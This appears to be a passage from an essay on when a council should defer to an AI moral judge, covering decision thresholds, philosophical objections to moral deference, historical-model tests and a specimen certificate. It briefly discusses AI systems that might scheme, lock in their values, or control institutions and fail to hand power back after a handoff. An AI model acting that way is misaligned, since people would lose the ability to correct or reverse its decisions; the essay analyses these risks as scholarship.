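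The council could protect itself by writing down its reason each time it overrules the judge and later sending those cases to adjudicators. Suppose it overruled the judge in six of the 34 disputes and the judge was wrong in five of them. The council would then get 94 questions right, more than if it always followed the judge. If the judge was wrong in only one of the six, the council would get 86 right and should overrule the judge less often.

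### How sure the council has to be

So far, every mistake has counted the same. In practice, evicting an innocent family is much worse than letting a guilty one stay. Let $g$ be the value of correcting a human mistake by following the judge, and $h$ the cost of adopting the judge's error where people had been right. Let $p$ be the chance that a given disagreement is a lead, which the tester estimates by adjudication. The expected benefit of following the judge is

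$$pg - (1-p)h,$$

and this is positive only if

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the council should follow the judge whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If adopting an error does three times as much harm as a correction does good ($h = 3g$), the threshold is 75%. Suppose 26 of 40 disagreements are leads and 14 are errors. The judge is right in most of them, but following it would do $26g$ of good and $42g$ of harm. The council would break even only with 30 leads and 10 errors.

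| Cost of adopting an error | Chance of a lead needed |
|---|---|
| One third of $g$ | 25% |
| Equal to $g$ | 50% |
| Three times $g$ | 75% |
| Nine times $g$ | 90% |

The stakes can differ even between two verdicts of the same judge. If the town follows the judge in excusing the eviction, it gains a little deterrence if the judge is right and makes innocent people homeless if the judge is wrong. Requiring 90% confidence in that verdict is therefore reasonable. When the judge condemns early separation, the risk of following it is mostly that farmers lose some money unnecessarily. If that loss is a third as bad as the harm to the calves from ignoring a correct verdict, 25% confidence is enough.

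Deferring in part can mean acting on a verdict one doesn't believe. The woman who treated the judge's condemnation of early separation as evidence ended up only 43% confident that the practice is wrong, but that is above 25%, so she has good reason to stop buying the milk. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, calls this active deference, as when a man wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about it. Adopting the belief too is a separate step, called doxastic deference, which the woman would take only partly.

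The tester's estimate of $p$ will be uncertain. For a single small decision this makes no difference, because the expected benefit depends only on the average estimate. A standing policy needs more caution, because if the estimate for farms is too high, the council will be overconfident in every farming dispute and its losses will add up. Estimates are also more likely to be too high for the domains the council picks because they look best.

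One cautious policy is to apply the rule to the low end of the interval. For the 40 disputes about animals, the low end was 49%, so the council should follow the judge only where the harm from adopting an error is at least slightly smaller than the benefit of a correction. With 160 disputes it was 62%, which allows deference where the harm is up to 1.6 times the benefit. Neither sample would justify deference where the harm is three times the benefit.

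Irreversible acts need a further margin. If the council pulls down the family's house, it gives up the chance to change its mind when better evidence arrives. Let $c$ be the value of that chance. The threshold then rises to

$$p > \frac{h+c}{g+h}.$$

With $h = 3g$ and $c = g/2$, it rises from 75% to 87.5%. The value of waiting depends on how likely new evidence is to change the decision, so it shrinks as the council becomes more certain.

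Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a farmer slaughters a calf while the council is deliberating, a later change of mind doesn't help the calf. The council has to subtract such losses from $c$, or it will repeat the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in models.

### What people lose by deferring

Some philosophers object to moral deference even when the person deferring is sure to get the right answer. Hills argues that we should want moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why early separation is wrong can follow an explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. A customer who only knows that the judge condemned the practice can't tell whether it would be acceptable to wait eight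 weeks, or whether separating lambs early is also wrong.

Hills thinks understanding also affects the moral worth of our actions. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing, and perhaps means well, but in her view his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

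She doesn't conclude that everyone should always decide for themselves. A person who would judge badly may do better to find someone reliable and do as they say, just as a person who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't imitate someone who can. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) goes further. It accepts that testimony gives at most knowledge and that understanding is better, but argues that this is no reason to ignore reliable testimony. Ignoring the judge doesn't give the customer any understanding of calves, and she could follow its verdict now while she keeps thinking about the reasons.

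Howell locates the problem in character. He imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as reliably as a map gives directions, and a man called Gary who consults it about everything. Gary acts rightly and is sensible about his own limits. But he may give to the poor only because the app told him to, and resent doing so. He may also be unable to connect the app's answers with anything else he believes. A generous person's beliefs, feelings and habits support one another, but someone can take a belief from an app without gaining the feelings and habits that usually accompany it. Similarly, Howell says, a person who is told that *Aida* is a great opera can believe it without wanting to hear it.

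Howell's objection goes further than Hills's, because explanations alone wouldn't satisfy it. He describes a trained ethicist, Urkel, who has no moral intuitions and gets his basic premises from the app. Urkel can explain and justify everything that follows from them, but he still seems to lack something. Ursula has no theory and explains herself poorly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should, and she seems the better person in an important way. Hills replies that trusting somebody can be a first step towards true and integrated moral judgment, and that the feelings may come later.

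Both objections are weaker against limited deference. Howell finds it less troubling to let someone else apply a value one already holds than to adopt a value one lacks. Peter already opposed sexism, so accepting the women's verdicts would have helped him act on his own commitment. Similarly, a councillor who hates needless suffering could use the judge to find out which farming practices cause it. But if the council accepted only this kind of help, it would miss some of the most valuable leads. These come up when people are wrong because they lack the relevant value, as many defenders of slavery were.

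In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch answers the objections by pointing to the people one might wrong. He argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, and that this sometimes requires us to defer to a moral expert. Dowding (2023) quotes his main example in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator at first thinks his country is in the right, then feels ashamed of this a few weeks later. His colleague Alon sees what is wrong with each war from the first day. When another war starts, it again looks justified to the narrator, who has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch thinks the narrator should believe Alon and vote against it.

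If the narrator voted for the war, or a council evicted the family, in order to exercise their own judgment, other people would suffer for the sake of their moral education. Howell mostly accepts this. He says the act of deferring need not be wrong, and that the risk of doing something impermissible may almost always outweigh the value of working things out alone. On Howell's view, Gary should use the app, though it is a pity that he needs to.

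Dowding objects that the narrator is only using Alon to predict his own considered judgment, because he expects to agree with Alon once he has calmed down, and isn't treating Alon as a moral expert. That seems right about where the evidence comes from, but it doesn't weaken the case for voting with Alon. Calm judgments are usually better than excited ones, and a good predictor of them is worth following. But the example depends heavily on the narrator later agreeing with Alon. People's views on farm animals may not change within a few weeks, and if they change because the judge persuaded them, their agreement is poor evidence that the judge was right.

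Deferring also doesn't remove the council's responsibility. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, accepts that we can gain moral knowledge from what others tell us, but argues that a false moral belief doesn't excuse the wrong someone does because of it. If she is right, a council that wrongly evicts the family can't escape blame by citing either the judge or its own sincere opinion, so her argument gives it no reason to prefer its own errors to the judge's.

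The loss of understanding is more serious for a council than for a private person in one respect. A customer who stops buying milk owes nobody an explanation, but the family can reasonably demand to know why it has to leave. Telling them that the judge said so is not an adequate answer, even if the judge was right. A council could therefore follow the judge's advice to spare someone a penalty even if it can't explain why, but impose a penalty only for reasons it can defend.

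### No deference, or handing over everything

The alternatives to partial deference are ignoring the judge and following it everywhere. If adopting an error does three times as much harm as a correction does good, following Judge C everywhere would gain $50g$ on animals and lose $150g$ on punishment. Ignoring it would gain and lose nothing, and following it only on animals would gain $50g$.

That comparison assumes the council knows which domain contains the leads and which contains the errors. Suppose it is only 70% sure that the 50 disagreements about animals are leads, and there is a 30% chance that they are all errors. Deferring on animals then has an expected result of $35g - 45g$, a loss of $10g$. Below 75% confidence, the council would do better to ignore the judge's verdicts, though it could still read the judge's arguments. Refusing to defer is therefore the right policy for an untested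 judge whenever its errors would do serious harm. The policy becomes hard to defend once good evidence has accumulated, because each mistake the council declines to correct continues to hurt someone.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the opposite proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by the research group Forethought. The blogger argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. Such systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people, and so less likely to make terrible moral mistakes.

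The essay doesn't propose a full handoff to today's systems. They would first have to show that they aren't scheming, that they are good at philosophy, that their preferences are coherent, and that they won't lock in whatever they currently value. They would also need enough intelligence for the decisions in question and a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Before the full handoff, people would make decisions in consultation with AI for a period. The essay therefore accepts partial deference for the near future, but only as a step toward a full handoff.

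Bentham's Bulldog argues against a permanent human veto by comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AI judges better, people who overrule it will usually be wrong. This is the track-record argument again, and it works only for a judge whose record is no longer mixed on anything that matters. Carlsen is better than a beginner in practically every position, and anyone can confirm it by counting his wins. But a veto over Judge C's verdicts on punishment would prevent 50 errors.

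A harder argument to answer is the essay's claim that people accept the moral changes they mind least, so the mistakes left for AI to correct will tend to be the ones people most want to keep. A council that can choose where to defer may defer on honesty and promises, where the judge mostly agrees with it, and refuse on farming, where the judge could do the most good. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore advice about wild animals in the same way. The council could reduce this problem by committing in advance to defer wherever the estimated chance of a lead passes a published threshold. But people still have to make the estimate, and adjudicators who share the council's prejudice will make it too low.

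According to the essay, some decisions may come too quickly for a person to weigh each verdict. For such decisions, limiting which questions the system may settle works better than limiting how much weight its verdicts carry, because a council can decide once which kinds of question the system may act on alone and which it must stop on.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an AI system could judge better than the voters on every subject and still have no right to rule them. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democratic participation is valuable mainly for its results, and points out that we already let elected representatives make decisions for us. But voters can remove representatives. Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise that limits the scope of AI's authority, in which people keep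 control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe.

One of its safeguards is to act only on plans that the leading companies' models all agree on. This could stop a single company from using its model to seize power. It protects less well against moral error, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The two policies differ most in whether people could reverse the decision. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people is risky too, because they have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The essay recommends that an early handoff include a legal process for reversing it, and that developers train the AIs to be wary of locking in their values. If the process works, $c$ is small and the case for trying a handoff is stronger. But after a full handoff, the AIs would control the legal system that must carry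 out the reversal. If they were wrong about when to give power back, people might be unable to correct that error or any other. A council that defers only on farms can stop as soon as it thinks the judge has gone wrong, because the judge has no say in whether it stops.

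## Whether a record can be shown on the questions where deference matters

A council that defers only on farms needs evidence that the judge is good on farms, and a critic may doubt that anyone could supply it. The tester can show that the judge condemns torturing a dog for fun, but the council never needed help with that. It needs help with the calves, where people disagree and she has no answer key. Call a question settled if nearly everyone who has examined it carefully agrees on the answer and has good grounds for it. The critic's argument then runs as follows:

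1. A tester can show that a judge has a good record only on settled questions, because only there does she know the right answers.
2. On settled questions people already have the right answers, so deferring to the judge adds little.
3. On unsettled questions deferring might add a lot, but the tester has no record to show.
4. So a rule that allows deference only where the judge has shown a good record allows it only where it is idle.

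This makes the missing check that McGrath describes a problem only for partial deference. People who want to ignore AI judges can accept the conclusion, and so can people who want to defer to them on everything.

### People who haven't settled the question themselves

The second premise assumes that everyone knows the same things. Someone can still be unsure about a question that those who have examined it consider settled. In Jones's example, Peter would have gained from trusting his housemates about sexism, even though most of them agreed with one another.

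Haste has the same effect as inexperience. On the first day of a war, a judge could give Enoch's narrator the verdict he would eventually accept once he was calmer.

So individuals can benefit from deferring to an AI judge on settled questions, but these gains come from catching up with other people. The judge is ahead of the majority only where the majority is wrong, and the critic's argument needs a different answer in those cases.

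### From settled cases to open ones

Physicists are confident that stars go on existing after they have receded too far for their light to reach us, though nobody can check. The reason, according to a reader commenting on Forethought's website, is that the laws of physics fit a great deal of evidence and don't depend on how far we can see. A tester could reason about an AI judge in the same way. If the judge does well on settled questions about animals, and reaches its verdicts on open questions in the same way, it should do about as well on the open ones.

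Unfortunately, the line between settled and open questions probably does make a difference. A language model learns from what people have written, so it can answer a settled question by repeating the answer people agree on, which it can't do for an open question.

Suppose the tester considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the judge applies sound principles and is right on 90% of settled questions and 80% of open ones. Under the other, it copies common opinion and is right on 98% of settled questions but only 50% of open ones. Before testing, she should expect it to be right on 65% of open questions. The judge then answers 49 of 50 settled questions correctly, which is about 13 times as likely if it copies common opinion. This excellent record should therefore lower her estimate for open questions, where she wanted to use the judge, to about 52%. If she thinks a principled judge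 would also score 98% on settled questions, the record doesn't help her distinguish between the two hypotheses, and her estimate stays at 65%.

The tester needs settled questions that the judge can't answer by copying. The best are probably ones that people get wrong at first and then agree about once somebody explains. Suppose a town lets landlords evict tenants after the police have visited an address three times. Many people might find this reasonable until somebody points out that it would let a landlord evict a woman for reporting her violent husband. If the judge objects to the rule unprompted, its answer is better than people's first answers, and the tester can confirm this because people accept the correction.

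A few such cases can provide strong evidence. If a principled judge would get 80% of them right and a copier 20%, the principled judge is 256 times as likely as the copier to get exactly six out of eight right. But lawyers have already criticised rules like this one in print, so the tester would have to invent her own cases.

Even a perfect score on these questions is a reason to trust the judge on only some of the open ones. People accept the correction about the landlords because they already believe that nobody should lose her home for being a victim. The judge noticed something they had missed, which is a reason to expect it to notice things in open cases too. But noticing more may not settle whether a calf's suffering matters as much as a child's. Two people can be aware of all the same considerations and still weigh them differently, and a record of noticing things is weak evidence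 about whose weights are right. Bentham, for example, was good at noticing neglected victims, but that told us little about whether to trust him on torture.

### Questions that people settled later

Some questions that were open in one century are settled in the next. A tester could check whether a judge was ahead of its time if the judge had formed its views before a question was settled. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious attempt to build something like this in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they retrained two sizes of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past.

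To compare the values of two models, researchers put 5,104 questions to each and condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers covering topics such as deception, loyalty and views about nature. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and lower when they point in different directions.

Qiu and colleagues use these models to set three challenges for alignment methods, which train an AI system to have certain values. The first is to keep up with people's values as they change over the centuries, and the second is to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the model that stands in for people is also retrained on the AI system's answers, and the score depends on whether the simulated people's values end up closer to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues added the third challenge because they worry about value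 lock-in, in which AI systems repeat a society's present values back to it until those values stop changing.

The second challenge comes closest to what our tester wants. At each step, the score is

$$\sum_{m} \max_{k \ge m} s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the system's similarity to the people of century $k$. Later centuries count for more, because closeness to the 21st century can raise every term in the sum while closeness to the 13th can raise only one.

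The best result, 31.7 out of a possible 45, came from a method that aligned the system with each century's current values without trying to predict later ones. The best method that projected recent changes forward scored 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive, but so far the results contain no evidence that anyone can train a system to anticipate later values.

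The challenge measures closeness to later values, and Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which changes were improvements, so a high score wouldn't have shown moral insight. To test for insight, the tester would have to use only questions where we have better grounds for the answer than today's consensus, such as whether women should have the vote, as with the historical reformers.

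Projecting trends also can't produce an idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that new concepts have been a main force in moral progress. If they are right, the method would miss some of the most important leads.

### Why a modern model already has the answers

The larger problem is that all 18 models began as Llama 3, which had been trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on the 13th-century texts. When the larger 13th-century model was asked how God is related to the king, its answer was that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A subject of Henry III is unlikely to have described monarchy as an outsider would. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. They report that the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical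 values.

The same problem affects testing a current judge on old controversies. A model that has read modern history will condemn slavery whether or not it has any moral insight, so its verdict isn't evidence of insight. Asking it to answer as someone from 1850 doesn't remove what it knows. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting modern models to write like people of the past didn't give convincing results, and that retrained models still reveal later knowledge. It concludes that only training a new model from scratch on old text is guaranteed to avoid this.

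Several groups have since done so. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with an earlier cutoff, trained to follow instructions using only documents from before that date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes smaller models trained on Polish text from before 1918.

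Modern knowledge is surprisingly hard to keep out of talkie. Levine and colleagues filtered its training texts for anachronisms, but it still contains information about the Allies' division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used Claude, a current model, to grade talkie's answers during its conversational training, and they accept that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. If talkie gave a verdict that was ahead of 1930, the tester couldn't rule out Claude as the source.

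So far these models seem to reproduce the moral views of their time. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of the Polish models continued with a stock hostile portrait of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The heading invites such a text, so the example shows that the model can produce the prejudice of its period, but not how often it does. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie complete sentences about contested practices. In the examples they print, talkie calls the death penalty and spanking children "justifiable" and marriage between races "unsuccessful". Many people still defend the death penalty and spanking, but the verdict on marriage is plainly wrong. None of the three verdicts looks ahead of its time. However, Yakura and colleagues favoured the position talkie took most often, so occasional dissent wouldn't appear.

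### What a clean historical test would take

The materials Yakura and colleagues used suggest a way to test for moral foresight, though that wasn't the purpose of their study. They drew their sentences from old opinion polls, including a 1936 Gallup question about whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. A tester could use the poll results to establish the majority view at the time, then count how often talkie disagreed with it and was right. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. If the twin gets a question right and talkie doesn't, the reason is probably talkie's training text and not its size.

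Few questions are suitable, though. Yakura and colleagues selected only 12 of about 420 poll questions, requiring among other things that each make sense to someone in 1930 and still matter today. If talkie answered nine of the 12 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 47% to 91%. The uncertainty would be greater if several questions, such as those about women's work and interracial marriage, depend on the same principle of equality.

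The test would also provide only indirect evidence about the judge the council wants to use, because it evaluates a way of training models. Yakura and colleagues suggest building a series of models with cutoffs between 1900 and 2000. If models built by one method were ahead of their time at every cutoff, there would be good reason to take a current model built the same way seriously. But far less text survives from before 1931 than a current model learns from. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A stronger model might find moral arguments that this one couldn't follow, so a failure would be weak evidence about what current judges can do.

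The tester could avoid the problem of old text by sealing a judge's verdicts today and opening them in 30 years, but that is far too slow for the council. The result might not be reliable either, because a popular judge could change the opinions it is later scored against. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematical models to study how norms change when people use AI often, and they warn of lock-in when the AI's values don't adapt. If millions of people came to accept the judge's view of dairy farming because they kept hearing it, the judge would score well in 2056 whether or not it was right.

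Anyone can test a model today by asking it which present taboos deserve questioning. *token and taboo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides a prompt for this, motivated by the concern that companies train models to be harmless by current standards. In America in 1850, such training would have discouraged a model from defending interracial relationships. A model that can't name any taboo worth questioning is unlikely to be ahead of people on many moral questions. But naming one is easy, and the tester still has to find out whether the model is right about it.

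### Choosing a judge by its record elsewhere

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way to choose an AI moral judge without an answer key to moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) and calls it arguably the most promising one. Several superintelligent AI systems, each far more capable than any person, would follow different epistemic constitutions, or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, another general principles, and a third might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. People would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put their moral questions to whichever system did best.

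How much this helps depends on whether the rules that work for forecasting also work for ethics. Suppose there are ten constitutions, and skill at checkable questions and skill at moral questions are both normally distributed across them with correlation $\rho$. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on checkable questions, so its expected moral skill is

$$1.54\,\rho$$

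standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the plan gains 0.77 standard deviations, but with a correlation of 0.1 it gains only 0.15.

Nobody knows how strongly a model's reliability in other domains correlates with its reliability on moral questions. The closest evidence is discouraging. Scale AI found that models' moral reasoning was largely unrelated to their results in mathematics and coding. But that test compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides how they form beliefs, and it didn't score whether their verdicts were right.

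Bentham's Bulldog has a similar doubt. Success in checkable fields might mostly come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. Imagine two systems that forecast equally well, only one of which gives weight to the intuition that an animal's pain is bad in itself. Testing their forecasts wouldn't reveal this difference, yet they would give opposite verdicts on the calves. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that a superintelligent system would at least lack some common human biases, such as our failure to take in large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would probably get closer than people do even if they fell short.

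Part of the plan works without any of this. If the council wants to know whether evicting thieves' families deters theft, it has some reason to trust a judge with a good record of forecasting the effects of policies, since anyone can check that record. If the judge finds no deterrent effect, the main argument for the eviction fails.

### The escalating ladder

The same essay describes a plan that relies on people's ability to recognise good philosophy. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. Once some systems reasoned better than their graders, those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after. Graders would judge how well a system reasoned, not whether they agreed with its conclusions, though they would treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence that the reasoning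 had gone wrong.

The plan depends on whether each generation can recognise reasoning better than its own. That is plausible up to a point, since many people can tell that a book of philosophy is excellent without being able to write it. But a commenter on Forethought's website finds it far from obvious that each generation will have this ability, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it might fail at some level.

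Occasional misjudgments by the graders wouldn't do much damage. If each of ten generations had a 90% chance of being a step up and a 10% chance of being a step down, the final generation would on average be eight steps above the first. A preference that all the graders share is much more harmful. If every generation slightly overrates eloquence, each will be more eloquent than the one before, and the graders will keep scoring this as progress. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues make this a realistic worry.

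Even a skilled judge may not reach the right answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree. The essay therefore suggests training several lines of AI graders and trusting them only on the subjects where they agree. Their agreement would be good evidence only if the lines made independent mistakes, which current models often don't.

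### Using our moral views to test the source that should correct them

One reply on Forethought's website suggests adding to Shulman's plan some philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. A system would then have to get the easy moral cases right as well as the forecasts. Another reader objects that this leaves open how to decide which answers to label as right. The tester would have to use her own moral views, even though she was consulting the judge to correct them.

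Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss an argument that would make this circularity fatal. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to the most ambitious version of the argument, evolution shaped our values in a similar way, favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were right. Telling an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgment and open to the same doubt.

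Coherentists deny that checking beliefs against other beliefs is viciously circular. In their view, a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest, and we can use it to test another even if it is itself open to doubt. A sailor who suspects one of her five clocks can check it against the other four, and later use it to check one of them. Similarly, the tester can doubt the common view of farm animals while relying on what she thinks about pets, children and cruelty. She would be arguing in a circle only if she used the common view of farm animals to decide whether the judge was right to reject it.

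This reply is strong against doubts about particular values. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who use evolution to challenge only our favouritism towards our own species, or only our wish to see wrongdoers suffer. A tester who takes these challenges seriously still has most of her moral views left. But if she doubts all her values at once, she has no trusted ones to check the others against. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all our values the least plausible kind, and suggest that it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs because of it. That is a good reason for the tester to carry on, though it doesn't prove that her values are right.

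Coherence can also protect a mistake. A slaveholder's views about race, property and religion might have been consistent and supported one another. Bentham's Bulldog likewise worries that careful reflection may only make an AI's beliefs consistent and leave its wrong starting points in place. Checking a verdict against other views is more useful when those views have different origins. If the tester's views about pets, infants and promises all support the judge's verdict on calves, they are unlikely to share one prejudice, whereas the slaveholder's views about race and property both served his interest in keeping slaves.

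Setting aside a suspect view can itself decide the question. If the tester removes every view that gives weight to species, the rest will favour the calves. If she removes every view about what wrongdoers deserve, she will judge punishments largely by their effects. She should score the judge twice, once with the suspect view and once without it. If the judge does well both times, its record doesn't depend on whether that view is right. If it does well only when she leaves the view out, she has found what the disagreement is about, but she hasn't shown that the judge has better moral judgment.

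### Where the objection holds

How much of the critic's argument survives depends on why a question is unsettled.

| Why people lack the answer | Example | What the tester can show |
|---|---|---|
| They haven't thought about it | A new councillor's question about a conflict of interest | A record on settled cases that the judge can't have copied |
| They have overlooked something | Evicting tenants after three police visits | A record on new cases where people accept the correction |
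| They lack facts | Whether evicting a family deters theft | A record on checkable facts and forecasts |
| They start from different basic values | Whether a calf's suffering counts as much as a child's | Mainly whether the judge contradicts itself |

The objection fails in the first three rows, because the tester can collect a record on questions close to those the council will ask. The inference from that record to a new question is uncertain, but so is every inference from a test to a new case. The objection mostly succeeds in the last row, because the tester has no comparable way to show that a judge is reliable. She can still disqualify a judge, for example by showing that it gives two different answers to the same question, and she can report which of people's other views support its verdict.

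A single domain usually contains several kinds of questions. After removing the unstable and factual disputes about animals, the tester might find that the annotators had overlooked something in 25 of the remaining 40, such as a cheap alternative to the practice, and that the other 15 depended on how much animals matter compared with people. If the AI had a good record of noticing what annotators overlook, that would justify deferring to it on the 25. The council could tell in advance which kind of dispute it had by asking whether both sides accepted the same list of considerations.

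For the other 15, the council would have to rely on its own estimate of how likely the judge is to be right. It might still follow the judge where a mistake would do little harm, but it couldn't cite the judge's record as its reason. In disputes about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a mistaken verdict could mean years in prison for someone, and the council would need much stronger evidence than anyone can now give it.

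## What a certificate for a mixed judge should state

By now the tester's judge may have a good record on some kinds of question, a bad one on others and none on the rest. The council only wants to know what it may use the judge for, and it can't learn that from a single "pass". Laboratory accreditors and medicine regulators already give approvals that cover only named uses.

### Approvals with a limited scope

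ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Clause 5.3, as reproduced by IECEx, requires a laboratory to define the range of activities for which it meets the standard and to claim to meet it only for those activities. An accreditor can therefore approve a laboratory for measuring lead in drinking water without approving it for measuring lead in paint. The certificates that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, issues under the standard refer to competence "for a defined scope" and to a public schedule that lists the scope.

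The laboratory also has to state its scope itself. European Accreditation's *Question on §5.3 Range of activities* explains that a link to the accreditor's website is not enough. A flexible scope lets some laboratories modify their tests without applying each time, but UKAS (2019) doesn't let it cover a new activity if the laboratory has never shown it can carry out the key components.

Laboratories often run tests that their accreditation doesn't cover, and they must report those results as non-accredited. In a joint statement with UKAS (2024), the Scottish infection-control body ARHAI warned that people had hesitated to use such tests and that this hesitation had hindered outbreak investigations. Just as new organisms will always appear before anyone has an accredited test for them, new moral questions will appear before anyone has tested a judge on them. A certificate should therefore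 distinguish domains where the judge failed from those where it hasn't been tested.

Medicines show what happens when people ignore the limits. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may generally prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* tells patients that the agency has not found the drug safe and effective for those uses. Off-label prescribing can still be good medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, it accounts for more than half of cancer drug use and often reflects cutting-edge expertise.

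Off-label prescribing can also do harm. The FDA had approved hormone replacement therapy for menopausal symptoms, but doctors also used to prescribe it to prevent heart disease, because observational studies suggested it would help. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, note that a randomised trial then found more heart disease and more breast cancer among the women who took it. In Quebec, *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016) followed 46,021 patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that about 12% of their prescriptions were off-label, and that these led to 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. Some of that difference may be due to the patients, since doctors are more likely to prescribe off-label when the approved drugs have failed.

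The missing evidence doesn't reliably turn up later, either. The FDA has approved trazodone only for depression, but Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million US prescriptions in 2019 were for something else, mostly insomnia. Americans spent nearly $195 million that year on trazodone for insomnia, about ten times what a typical trial for drug approval costs. But a manufacturer has little reason to pay for the trial, because the drug already sells and a bad result would cut its sales. The developer of a moral judge would be in the same position if the judge were certified for one domain but people consulted it about everything. The developer could only lose customers by testing it on punishment.

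### A specimen certificate

No established scheme seems to certify the moral verdicts of AI systems. The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company could meet it whatever verdicts its model gives about evictions. The certificate below is therefore invented, along with the judge and all the numbers.

*Judge D, version 4.1, used in English with the town council's standard instructions. The tester put 400 cases to it in each domain. This certificate lapses when the developer changes the model, when the council changes the instructions, or after twelve months.*

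| Domain | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest in public office | Rely on it | Right on 384 of 400 settled cases, and on 51 of 60 new cases that most people get wrong until somebody explains them |
| Farming practices | Use it as one voice among several | Adjudicators preferred its verdict in 40 of 60 disputes |
| Care of the dying | Use it only for arguments | Contradicted itself on 80 of 400 cases, but named 91% of the considerations that doctors and nurses had listed |
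| Punishment | Do not use it | Adjudicators preferred its verdict in 7 of 35 disputes, and 30% of its factual claims about deterrence were false |
| Everything else | Untested | None |

*If a question belongs to two domains, the lower grade applies. The grade for farming does not cover questions that depend on how much animals matter compared with people.*

Under the first grade, a councillor may adopt the judge's verdict without working through the reasons, for example when she asks whether she may vote on a contract with her brother-in-law's firm. The grade rests mainly on the judge's accuracy on the 60 new cases, which it couldn't have got right by copying common opinion. Even the low end of the 95% interval for that accuracy is 74%. A mistake also does fairly little harm, since the council can usually hold the vote again.

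On farming, the judge disagreed with the majority in 120 cases. Forty of these disagreements disappeared when the tester reworded the case, corrected the facts or swapped irrelevant details, and she set aside 20 more that depended on how much animals matter. Her adjudicators had been right on about 80% of disputes with known answers. After correcting for their mistakes, she estimates that the judge was right in 78% of the remaining 60, with an interval from 57% to 95%. If the true figure is 57%, following the judge makes sense only if the harm from adopting one of its errors is at most 1.3 times the benefit of a correction. The council should therefore weigh the judge's verdict alongside what vets and farmers say. The farmers among the adjudicators preferred the judge's verdict about as often as the others did, and without that agreement the tester should have given a lower grade.

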